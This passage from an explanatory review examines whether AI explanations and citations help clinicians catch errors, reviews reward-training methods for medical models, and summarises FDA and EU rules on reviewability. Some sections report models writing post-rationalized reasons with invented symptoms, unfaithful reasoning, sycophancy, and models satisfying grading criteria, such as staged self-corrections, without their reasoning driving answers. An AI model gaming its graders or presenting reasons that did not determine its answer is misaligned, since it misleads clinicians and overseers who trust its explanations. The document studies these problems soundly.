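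The stronger finding is that citations raised trust even though people rarely looked at them. People also gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, probably because they checked answers they already doubted. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more.

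Ding and colleagues measured non-experts' self-reported trust, not whether they accepted wrong answers. Physicians have more at stake and can compare an answer with their own medical knowledge, but they have little time. If they check citations as rarely as Ding's participants did, we can learn little from the careful readings in the CORA study about most of the citations physicians will see.

### Radiologists and written reasoning

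An explanation on the screen is harder to overlook than a link. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case included a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

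The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One had no help, and the other three saw GPT-4's advice in different formats:

- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis, listing the five likeliest conditions in order with a short justification for each
- written reasoning that led step by step to one diagnosis

Radiologists who saw the written reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list. Neither the single diagnosis nor the list improved accuracy statistically significantly over no help.

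Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps physicians recognise when the model is wrong. They tested this by counting how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's, and separated the cases by whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. When GPT-4 gave a list of diagnoses, they counted matches with the top one.

| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Single diagnosis | List of five | Written reasoning |
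|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When the list's top diagnosis was wrong, most radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possible diagnoses looks complete, so physicians stop considering others. They did not test this explanation.

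Written reasoning looks much better than the list, but no better than a single diagnosis without reasoning. Radiologists matched about 30% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses in both groups. If reading the reasoning had helped them catch errors, the figure should have been lower in the group that saw it.

When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through faulty reasoning, radiologists agreed with it 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasoning was sound. They seem to have judged the diagnosis mainly against their own reading of the case. Physicians on Savage and colleagues' team had found visible errors in most of GPT-4's rationales for wrong answers, so written reasoning can contain useful warnings, but the radiology results suggest that physicians may not act on them.

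The radiologists also gave only one diagnosis per case, after seeing the advice, so these match rates count a radiologist who would have made the same mistake unaided as having followed GPT-4. Schemmer and colleagues designed their own rates to avoid this problem. GPT-4 was wrong on only four of the 20 cases with written reasoning, five with a single diagnosis and seven with the list, so each group faced a somewhat different set of errors. This matters because a wrong diagnosis that fits the images well would mislead more radiologists in any format.

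The accuracy of GPT-4's advice also varied with the format. It was 80% with written reasoning, 75% with a single diagnosis and 65% for the top diagnosis on the list. Written reasoning therefore gave one more correct diagnosis in 20 cases than the single-diagnosis format, which can add up to five points to a radiologist's score. That is a large part of the 7.2-point advantage of written reasoning over a single diagnosis.

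Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did better with written reasoning than with the other two formats. The advantage disappeared when the comparison included only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or wrong in all three. Radiologists diagnosed 94.0% of these cases correctly with written reasoning and 95.8% with the list.

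The researchers object, fairly, that this restriction discards the cases where the choice of format mattered most. Scores were also so close to 100% that there was little room for any format to stand out. But in the discarded cases, one format gave better advice than another, so those cases cannot show whether the written reasoning helped radiologists judge the same advice better. Written reasoning may well be a good way to get advice from GPT-4, but the evidence that it helps physicians tell good advice from bad is much weaker.

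The radiologists' accuracy differed across the three groups, but they rated the advice about equally helpful in all three, so their ratings would not have shown which format was best.

### Heatmaps and made-to-order explanations

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) varied the quality of AI advice separately from whether clinicians saw an explanation. In their randomized study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. An AI model that read chest X-rays gave its own estimates. The researchers used a reasonably accurate model for some patients and a deliberately biased one for others. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations.

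The explanations were heatmaps, which mark the areas of an X-ray that most influenced the model. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one of the biased models, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, that have nothing to do with pneumonia.

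| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The figures are changes from the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0%. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11 points. Adding heatmaps recovered about two of those points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

These explanations gave clinicians a clue to how the model had gone wrong. A heatmap centred on the bones is a good reason to distrust a diagnosis of pneumonia, but most clinicians did not use it that way. Some may not have known what to look for. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reported that nearly 67% of the participants did not know AI models could be systematically biased, and that the researchers thought text might work better than images. A faithful explanation can therefore fail to protect clinicians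 from a bad answer if they do not see what it implies.

Heatmaps may add little even when the model is good. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a visual explanation brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

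Text explanations can persuade. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) had three experienced doctors judge 500 pairs of patient complaints and diagnoses from Russian medical records, each with an explanation written by GPT-3.5. The researchers had given GPT-3.5 the diagnosis and asked it why the complaints fitted, so the explanations were post-rationalizations by design. The doctors later judged most of the same pairs again without explanations.

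All three doctors agreed with more diagnoses when they saw an explanation. The first agreed with 426 with an explanation and 399 without one, the second with 397 and 378, and the third with 455 and 414. Each doctor accepted between 38 and 48 diagnoses only with the explanation, and between 7 and 17 only without it.

The doctors always saw the explanations first, so they may have become stricter between the two stages. But remembering the explanations could have made the effect look smaller than it was. Umerenkov and colleagues did not test whether the explanations made the doctors accept wrong diagnoses. Most of the diagnoses came from the patients' own physicians and may have been right. If so, agreeing more often was an improvement. The explanations were not reliable, however. When a medically trained member of the team closely examined 40 that at least two doctors had marked as faulty,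 24 contained symptoms the patient had not reported. The doctors had identified invented symptoms in only 12.

### Separating the citation from the answer

To isolate the effect of a citation, researchers have to control both the answer and the evidence. Chanda and colleagues propose pairing correct and incorrect answers with supporting sources, sources that are only on the same subject, contradicting sources, or no sources, which gives eight combinations. If these were assigned at random, a physician's belief in the answer could not determine which kind of citation appeared beside it.

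Suppose physicians correctly choose acetazolamide to prevent mountain sickness, and the system then recommends digoxin. One group sees only the recommendation, and the other also sees a cited passage about altitude illness that doesn't show that digoxin prevents it. If fewer physicians in the second group kept acetazolamide, the citation itself would have made them more likely to give up the correct answer. If both groups kept it at the same rate, the pattern in the CORA study probably arose because physicians who already believed an answer were more likely to see support for it.

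Correct answers would need the same comparison between a passage that supports the answer and one that is merely relevant. If only the supporting passage made physicians more likely to adopt the answer, they would be responding to what the passage establishes. If both passages raised adoption equally, physicians would be responding to the presence of a plausible source.

Wrong answers with real support are the hardest to produce, because the source has to be wrong too. Researchers could use a superseded guideline or alter a passage, then tell the physicians afterwards. As a precedent, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* showed clinicians AI-recommended insulin doses with deliberately scrambled explanations, without warning them.

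Future studies should ask physicians for their final answer before they rate the citations. In the CORA study, physicians rated every passage first, which may have made them read more closely or feel committed to an answer they had just marked as supported. Recording their confidence in the original answer would also show whether citations mainly sway physicians who were already unsure.

Such an experiment would need many more wrong answers than CORA gave. If half of the system's answers were wrong and physicians were right 70.8% of the time unaided, 736 decisions would include about 260 tests of resistance (65 for each kind of citation), compared with 48 in the whole CORA study. But physicians who noticed that half the advice was wrong might stop trusting the system, and then the results would not apply to a product that is usually right. Keeping CORA's error rate would avoid this problem,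 but reaching 260 tests would then take about 4,000 decisions, or around 250 physicians answering 16 questions each.

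## Can a model be trained or built so that its answer depends on the evidence it shows?

Such experiments would show how clinicians respond to a system's evidence, but developers can also try to change how the system uses that evidence. One strategy is to train the language model by rewarding reasoning that uses evidence well. The other is to have the language model only record the facts and use conventional software to compute the answer from them.

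Reward training, or *reinforcement learning*, works by comparison. The model writes several responses to the same question, each response gets a score, and the training adjusts the model's parameters to make the better responses more likely. If $R_i$ is the score of response $i$, a common measure of how well it did within its group is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

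Suppose four of eight responses give the right answer and score 1, and the other four score 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right response gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. The +1 applies to everything in a right response, including reasons that did not affect the answer.

Basu and Chakraborty cite work by Han and colleagues in which rewarding models only for correct answers made their written reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful without lowering accuracy. But in Basu and Chakraborty's own tests, the models whose answers depended most on their written steps, such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had been trained with reinforcement learning. Those models differ from the others in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

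### Three ways to reward the use of evidence

In *MedCEG*, Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for covering a *critical evidence graph*, a map of the findings and inferences that lead to the right answer. They built graphs for about 10,000 difficult cases. For each case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rationale, and three other models broke it into links such as "biopsy confirms diagnosis of invasive ductal carcinoma". They kept a link if at least two of the three models found it. Software then traced the links back from the answer and removed shortcuts, such as a direct link from a breast mass to cancer when another chain led from the mass to a biopsy to cancer.

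During training, another model extracts a graph from each response and compares it with the reference:

$$R=0.6\,R_{\text{answer}}+0.3\,R_{\text{reasoning}}+0.1\,R_{\text{format}}$$

Half of the reasoning score is for mentioning the graph's concepts, 30% for stating the links between them, and 20% for joining those links into one chain. A correctly formatted response scores 1 if the answer is right and the reasoning is perfect, 0.7 if the answer is right but the reasoning matches nothing in the graph, and 0.4 if the answer is wrong but the reasoning is perfect. Because the formula only adds the scores, a model can earn full marks without its answer depending on its reasoning.

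The reference graph comes from a model's account of the case, not a clinician's. The extraction instructions also tell the models to add essential steps missing from the text, such as a biopsy between a mass and a diagnosis. When Mu and colleagues compared 1,000 rationales with the published case reports, the rationales covered 82% of the key reasoning.

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores each step instead. The model searches for documents over several turns, and an LLM judge marks every turn against the relevant items on a list of 15 yes-or-no criteria. Clinicians helped design the criteria around five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision. One criterion is whether a search query keeps details that matter, such as the patient's age group. Another is whether the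 cited passages support the claims attributed to them.

The training signal for step $k$ of response $i$ combines the final answer with these marks:

$$A_{i,k}=A_i^{\text{answer}}+0.05\,A_{i,k}^{\text{step}}$$

The first term is the same for every step in a response. The second compares a step with others the model took when it had similar evidence. Giving credit step by step seems to matter. The researchers' larger model averaged 61.2% on medical questions with this method. When they instead gave each whole response a single score on the same criteria, it averaged 56.8%, hardly better than the 56.5% it reached when they rewarded only right answers.

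*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn 841 US guideline documents into 2,793 small programs. Each program takes a patient's details and returns the guideline's recommendation, so it can also give the correct answer when those details change.

Suppose a rule recommends acetazolamide only when the planned climb is fast and the kidney test is normal. A training question might include the fast climb and the rule's recommendation of the drug but leave out the kidney result. To work out what the rule would recommend if the climb were slow, the model has to infer that the kidney test was normal, change the speed of the climb and apply the rule again, which now gives no drug.

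The model first learned to imitate worked solutions to both ordinary and changed-patient questions. The final stage used only ordinary questions, with a reward of 1 for the right recommendation, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an invalid format. Shen and colleagues also tried rewarding answers about changed patients, but the version without that reward did best on their benchmarks. The final reward therefore doesn't depend on the reasoning or on whether the answer changes when the patient is changed.

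Of the three methods, this one comes closest to teaching a model to derive its answer from the patient's details. But MedGuideX doesn't read guidelines when it answers. It relies on the rules it learned from them in training, which can go out of date.

### Better answers or better-written reasons?

All three methods raised accuracy. The table gives averages over each study's own benchmarks, so its rows are not comparable with one another.

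| System | Starting model | Before training | With a simpler method | With the full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCEG | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2% | 57.6% (imitating written reasoning) | 60.7% |
| FaithMed | Qwen3-4B | 49.9% | 56.5% (rewarding only right answers) | 61.2% |
| MedGuideX | Qwen3.5-9B | 53.3% | 56.2% (an LLM judge checks reasoning against guidelines) | 58.8% |

The MedCEG figures are averages calculated from the individual benchmark scores, because some of the paper's published averages do not match those scores. Most of MedCEG's improvement came before the graph reward, which added about three points. More than half of FaithMed's advantage over training that rewards only correct answers came from one set of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%.

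The written reasoning also scored higher. On cases that each model had answered correctly, three LLM judges gave MedCEG's reasoning 8.64 out of 10, compared with 7.89 for the best competitor. Human experts scored 100 responses from each model, and 73.6% of the judges' scores were within half a point of theirs. FaithMed's average score on its criteria rose by about 15.5 points. For the larger model, the score for appraising evidence rose from 26.1% to 48.5%.

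Shen and colleagues asked two physicians to compare MedGuideX's reasoning with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.0, without telling them which was which. They used 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly, and each physician judged 20. Excluding ties, the physicians preferred MedGuideX in 92.3% of judgments on completeness, 85.0% on faithfulness to the case, 79.3% on validity and 51.5% on clarity. The percentages imply that, of the 40 judgments on faithfulness, MedGuideX won 17, lost 3 and tied 20.

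GPT-5.0 answered 55.0% of the full benchmark correctly, compared with 41.4% for MedGuideX. The physicians saw only cases that both models had answered correctly, so their preferences cannot show whether MedGuideX's reasoning would help a clinician spot its mistakes.

The researchers did not remove or change evidence to see whether the answer would change in any of these evaluations. They measured accuracy and had the text graded, and they used "faithfulness" to mean that the text agreed with the case or the cited passage.

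Many of FaithMed's criteria reward explicit statements. One requires a visible self-correction, and its example of a pass begins "I initially thought this was tension pneumothorax". A model can meet that criterion by writing a false start that didn't affect its answer. Other criteria require the model to state that a passage applies to the patient, or to express uncertainty. If two models used a passage in the same way, the one that wrote about doing so would score higher.

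Basu and Chakraborty showed that a model can write more about its steps without its answer depending on them much more. They told DeepSeek-V3.2, which was classifying film reviews, to explain why each step was necessary. The model wrote more steps, averaging 17.6 instead of 12.3, but removing one changed the answer about as often as before (15.4% of the time, compared with 14.1%).

FaithMed's training improved accuracy as well as wording. Some of its criteria also concern what the model does, such as writing more precise search queries, which can retrieve better documents. But a model could search better, answer better and still write reasons that do not determine its answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to satisfy the criteria without eliminating unsupported claims.

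One of their published examples would make a good test. A 12-year-old with leprosy has four numb patches of skin. The model cites a passage that defines the more extensive form as six or more patches, and it chooses two drugs instead of three. Changing "six" to "three" in the passage would test whether the choice depended on the source, and changing the child's four patches to eight would test whether it depended on the patient.

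### Rewarding the dependence itself

*MedAgent-R1* ties the answer to the evidence more closely than MedCEG's summed reward does, by making credit for a right answer depend on how well the retrieved evidence supports the explanation. This penalises unsupported explanations, but a well-supported post-rationalization could still earn the full reward.

Basu and Chakraborty go further and propose rewarding a model when its answer depends on its individual reasoning steps. Their method, LC-CoSR, also includes a mathematical bound intended to keep training stable. It reached a reward of −0.13, compared with −0.34 for two earlier methods, where higher is better. This reward is the quantity the method trains for, and a clinician cannot tell from it how many medical answers came to depend on the reasons shown with them.

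This reward could also make a model abandon a diagnosis that the remaining findings still support, because it trains the model to react to every missing step. Basu and Chakraborty found that models whose answers depended more on their steps were more prone to sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. The altered trials of mustard gas showed that readily following the text in the prompt is dangerous when that text is wrong.

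### Computing a decision from recorded facts

The second strategy avoids having to train this dependence into a language model. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. It works in five steps:

1. An LLM turns the trial's entry criteria into formal conditions, such as a diagnosis or a minimum age, and records how they combine.
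2. An LLM looks in the patient's record for the value of each condition. It marks the value *observed* if the record establishes it, *imputed* if a stated policy for missing data supplies it, and *unresolved* otherwise.
3. A *solver*, a program that checks whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true together, makes the decision.
4. The solver finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision. The researchers call these the *pivotal conditions*.
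5. An LLM writes up the result for the clinician but cannot change the decision.

The rule for the decision is

$$\text{eligible}\iff \text{trial conditions}\wedge\text{recorded facts can all be true}$$

In one published case, a 65-year-old man becomes breathless after a hip replacement. The trial is for people with a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs), and one of its criteria is that patients must be at least 18. The first row of the table follows that criterion from the chart to the decision, and the other two rows are hypothetical.

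| The chart | What the LLM records | What the solver finds | What the clinician reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| "65 yo male" | Age 65, observed | 65 ≥ 18, so the criterion is met | Age criterion met, with the quotation |
| "17 yo male" | Age 17, observed | 17 < 18, so the patient is ineligible | Ineligible; being 18 or over would remove this obstacle |
| No age, and no policy for missing ages | Unresolved | The criterion could be met | Possibly eligible, assuming an age of at least 18 |

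Here the link between the recorded age and the decision is part of the program. The researchers' other tests suggest that a language model does not make this link reliably. Even when they gave LLM-based matchers the separate conditions and filled in the missing values according to the policy, the matchers reached the decision the policy required in only 71% to 81% of cases.

### When the chart is silent

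VERDICT found the man with the suspected clot eligible, although the chart confirmed only one entry requirement, his age. Its rationale listed 12 more items to check at the visit, including the scan needed to confirm the clot. A competing LLM-based system, ZSPM, rejected the same patient, mostly because the chart lacked this information.

"Eligible" here means that no recorded or assumed fact rules the patient out. This is a sensible rule for trial screening, since staff will examine the patient before enrolment. It would be a poor rule for prescribing acetazolamide, because a missing kidney test could count as a pass. How the system handles missing data therefore matters as much as its logic. VERDICT disagreed with the official labels in 59 cases from one benchmark, and 31 of those disagreements came from how it filled in missing information.

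The written rationale can also make it hard to tell a fact from an assumption. In another published case, a 10-year-old boy has symptoms of sleep apnea, and the trial requires a stable medical history with no change in medicines that affect sleepiness. His chart mentions neither. VERDICT's rationale lists this criterion as met, but also includes his medication history among the things to confirm.

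One clinician compared VERDICT's rationales with those of two competitors, without knowing which system had written them. Each comparison used 16 patient-trial pairs. VERDICT won 13 and tied 3 against ZSPM. It won 11, tied 2 and lost 3 against LLMMatch, a matcher that the researchers had built and tuned themselves.

These are one person's judgments on small samples in which the researchers deliberately included many disagreements between the systems. The researchers report that VERDICT's rationales won or tied even in the group of cases where only the competitor's decision matched the reference answer. They take this as a sign that the rationales are useful in themselves, but it also suggests that a clear rationale can appeal to a clinician when the decision is wrong.

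### Changing the record and asking again

VERDICT's developers tested whether changing the evidence changed the decision, which the teams that trained models with rewards did not do. They took patients whom a system had rejected and had an LLM edit each record to remove the system's stated reasons. A second LLM checked the edits, and the same system then judged the patient again. If the stated reasons had determined the rejection, the patient should now qualify.

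VERDICT reversed its decision in 327 of 388 cases (84.3%), while the LLM-based matchers reversed theirs in 26.6% to 65.0% of their cases. Some of the failures to reverse may reflect incomplete explanations, since a matcher that gave only one of its two reasons for rejecting a patient would still reject the patient for the other. But a clinician or patient who acted on the stated reason would be misled.

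Changing the pivotal conditions inside the solver always reverses the decision. The reversal rate was lower in this test because an LLM had to rewrite the record and VERDICT's own LLM had to read it again. A clinician reviewed a sample of the edited records and judged 7 of VERDICT's 15 valid, compared with 86 of 103 for the other matchers. After the researchers adjusted for this, VERDICT's rate was 80.9% (95% confidence interval 56.0% to 95.0%), and the best competitor's was 72.7% (65.0% to 82.3%). VERDICT probably does better, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The researchers tested only changes from ineligible to eligible.

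### The language model still reads the chart

VERDICT's guarantee applies only after the facts reach the solver. If the LLM records a father's pulmonary embolism as the patient's own, the solver will compute a wrong decision even though its logic is correct. A clinician who reads the quotation beside that fact may notice the mistake. A fact the LLM missed is harder to catch, because there is no quotation to check and the rationale may list the condition as undocumented.

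In the benchmark with official labels, errors in translating the criteria or the record affected 10 of 363 decisions (2.8%). But both benchmarks used synthetic patients with short records, with a median length of 440 characters in one and 854 in the other. A real hospital chart can run to many pages and contain contradictions. The solver also has no medical knowledge to check entries against, so it would treat a mistyped test result as correct.

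Computing an answer also requires rules explicit enough to run as a program. Trial criteria come close, but guidelines often do not. Shen and colleagues extracted 4,750 candidate recommendations and turned 2,793 of them into working programs. They discarded 827 for not pairing a condition with an action. A hospital could run such a program directly on a traveller's kidney result and planned climb, instead of using it to train a model. The recommendation would then depend on those two entries, but a language model might still have to find them in the chart.

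## What do the rules require a clinician to be able to review?

A program that applies a guideline's rule to two chart entries can show a clinician exactly why it recommended a drug, but a language model cannot. Neither US nor European law makes clear whether a language model has to. In the United States, software may be exempt from regulation as a medical device if a professional can check its recommendations. The European Union requires transparency and oversight for the systems it regulates, but these requirements do not apply to AI medical devices until August 2028.

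### The US exemption

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including software. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on this exemption, lists four criteria that the software must meet:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
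2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

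The criteria apply to each function separately, so one product can contain both regulated and unregulated functions. Software that gives recommendations to patients instead of professionals remains a device.

All four criteria concern what the software is intended to do, so a product that lets physicians check its sources would not necessarily lose the exemption just because few physicians checked them.

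The guidance describes the FDA's current thinking and is not binding. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one the agency issued on 6 January.

### What developers should disclose

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling (the written information supplied with it) give the clinician:

- the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
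- the medical information it needs, how to obtain that information, why it is relevant and how good it has to be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies
- with each recommendation, the relevant facts about the patient and anything unknown, such as a missing or unexpected value

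Clinicians should also be able to identify and consult the underlying sources, and see the date or version of any guideline. The FDA warns against information overload and wants the details most relevant to the decision presented first. Developers may choose another approach if it still allows independent review, and some may need to test whether users can understand what the software shows them.

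The guidance compares similar products that differ in what they disclose. One ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It meets the fourth criterion because it identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, and shows which studies best match the patient. Another ranks treatments for depression in much the same way, but it doesn't make the full reports available or show which studies best match the patient, so the FDA would regulate it as a device. By that standard, a reference that the clinician cannot open may not be enough to meet the criterion.

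### Urgent decisions

Software for urgent decisions cannot qualify for the exemption by disclosing the basis for its recommendations. The FDA does not consider software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review that basis. Software that analyzes a patient's record and raises an alarm for sepsis is therefore a device, even if it cites its evidence well.

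The agency connects this to automation bias, which it divides into following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. It argues that urgency increases the bias by leaving too little time to consider other information.

The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded time-critical software under the third criterion. According to the law firm Covington, critics objected that the statute contains no such limit. The January 2026 revision moved the exclusion to the fourth criterion, and the version of 29 January deleted a leftover reference to it. Covington concludes that the overall approach is unchanged and that developers still don't know when a decision counts as time-critical. One of the FDA's examples gives some indication, since it treats software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours as a device.

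*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, from another law firm, Cooley, objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aerospace paper from 2004, and points out that physicians make urgent decisions all the time. The agency could have cited better evidence, such as the experiment in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions about mammograms. That experiment supports the general concern, but not the claim that urgency makes the bias worse. Having enough time also doesn't guarantee a review, since clinicians may trust an answer because it has citations, without reading them.

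### A single recommendation

The 2022 guidance also required software to offer a list of options. A tool that named one drug failed the third criterion, even if only one drug was suitable. The FDA now says it will use *enforcement discretion*, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device requirements, when "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software otherwise meets the criteria.

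Cooley describes this as allowing such software to count as "non-device". The FDA's text is more limited, because under it a specific output or directive still fails the third criterion. The agency has chosen not to enforce the rule, and could presumably reverse that choice without a change in the law.

The old requirement may not have protected clinicians much. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists more often gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 when that diagnosis was first in a list than when it appeared alone, although GPT-4 made different errors in the two formats.

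Covington notes that the guidance does not explain how to decide when only one option is clinically appropriate. One of the FDA's own examples is a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, but for many infections more than one antibiotic would be reasonable.

### What "basis" can mean for an antibiotic

Suppose a physician asks such a system what to prescribe for a woman with an uncomplicated bladder infection who took trimethoprim two months ago and has no recent kidney test in her chart. The system recommends nitrofurantoin and quotes a guideline that lists it as the preferred drug for patients who have recently taken trimethoprim. Its answer also includes the earlier prescription, the missing kidney test, and an explanation that bacteria are more likely to resist a drug the patient has recently taken.

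The "basis" for this recommendation could mean any of four things.

| Possible meaning | What the system provides | What the physician can review |
|---|---|---|
| The sources cited | The guideline passage and its date | Whether the passage supports nitrofurantoin for this patient |
| The patient data used | Symptoms, the trimethoprim prescription, a note that the kidney test is missing | Whether the entries match the chart and whether anything important is absent |
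| The method and its validation | A description of the search and the model, with test results | Whether the reported tests covered similar patients and how often the system was right |
| The process that produced this answer | A written reason about resistance | Whether the reason is good medicine, but not whether it determined the answer |

The physician can check the guideline and the chart directly, but confirming the trimethoprim prescription does not show whether the model took it into account. The validation results describe the system's performance over many cases, so they can justify a general level of confidence but cannot show whether this answer is wrong.

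Suppose the model recommends nitrofurantoin for nearly every bladder infection, whatever is in the chart. The drug might suit this woman, but the next patient may have poor kidney function, which is a reason to avoid it. A developer could detect this by changing the chart and asking again, but the FDA's recommendations for the fourth criterion do not include such a test.

Parts of the guidance suggest that clinicians need to be able to review only the sources and patient data. The FDA wants clinicians to make decisions using their own judgment. If the physician can use the guideline and the chart to reach the nitrofurantoin recommendation on their own, that aim is met regardless of how the model chose the drug. This standard matches the first sense of "interpretable", in which a clinician can follow and check the argument for an answer.

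Other passages seem to require more. The FDA says clinicians benefit from understanding "how the logic was applied for the patient". In another example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion partly because clinicians cannot learn "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". Identifying those variables requires knowing what caused the recommendation. If a program applies fixed rules, the developer can show the rule and the values entered. A language model can write an equally clear account that names the wrong variables. Claude's explanations, for example, left out mental status, the variable that had most affected its answer.

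The guidance also refers repeatedly to the sources that software relies on. If the citation was a post-rationalization, the model did not rely on the guideline it cited. No one could supply the real source, because the model's knowledge of the drug comes from a very large body of training text. The FDA also expects recommendations to come from "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies, and a developer cannot easily show that knowledge from training meets that standard.

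A strict reading of these passages could therefore leave many language-model products outside the exemption. The FDA has neither adopted nor rejected that reading in the guidance. The guidance lists "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a developer might describe, but Covington observes that it does not address how a medical chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria. The safest conclusion for now is that the guidance clearly calls for reviewable sources, patient data and validation, but leaves open how far a developer has to show what produced an individual answer.

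### Which medical systems the EU AI Act covers

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) and the Act's annexes describe two ways medical AI can fall into that category.

The first route to high-risk status is through product law. The MDCG (2025), the EU's coordination group on medical devices, explains that an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that certifies products. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that nearly all medical devices need this assessment. The exceptions are devices in the lowest class, Class I, that are neither sterile nor used for measuring. The firm argues that manufacturers cannot avoid high-risk status by self-certifying,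 even for Class I software.

Device law would probably cover the antibiotic system if its developer intended it to recommend treatment for individual patients. It might not cover a general-purpose chatbot, even if physicians asked the chatbot the same question, because coverage depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose for the product.

The second way is through a list of sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples, including software that prioritises patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment or diagnosis, and software that evaluates eligibility for preventive screening.

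### Transparency, oversight and explanation

The Act's transparency rule, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for *deployers*, such as hospitals, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A system's instructions must cover its intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and include information that helps deployers interpret that output. This seems to require developers to describe whatever explanations a system can give, but not to guarantee that they are faithful.

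The Act's introductory text goes further, with the aim that deployers should be able to "understand how the AI system works", as quoted on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72* page. But a hospital could understand that a system searches guidelines and passes them to a language model, and still not know why the system recommended nitrofurantoin to one patient.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system, who in a hospital would often be clinicians. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since in the trial that Sánchez describes, planted errors misled physicians with 20 hours of AI training. The duty to enable correct interpretation also doesn't settle whether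 a clinician must be able to learn what caused an answer. The article refers to the "interpretation tools and methods available", and no available tool can reliably identify what caused a language model's answer.

Unlike the FDA's exemption, these duties don't depend on how much time the clinician has. A person would still need to be able to interpret and override an urgent recommendation from a high-risk system.

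The Act also gives some people a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, someone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right belongs to the affected person, not the clinician, and covers only Annex III uses. A patient refused screening after an AI eligibility check might be able to use it, but the woman with the bladder infection could not if the antibiotic system were high-risk only as a medical device.

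### What applies in late 2026

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

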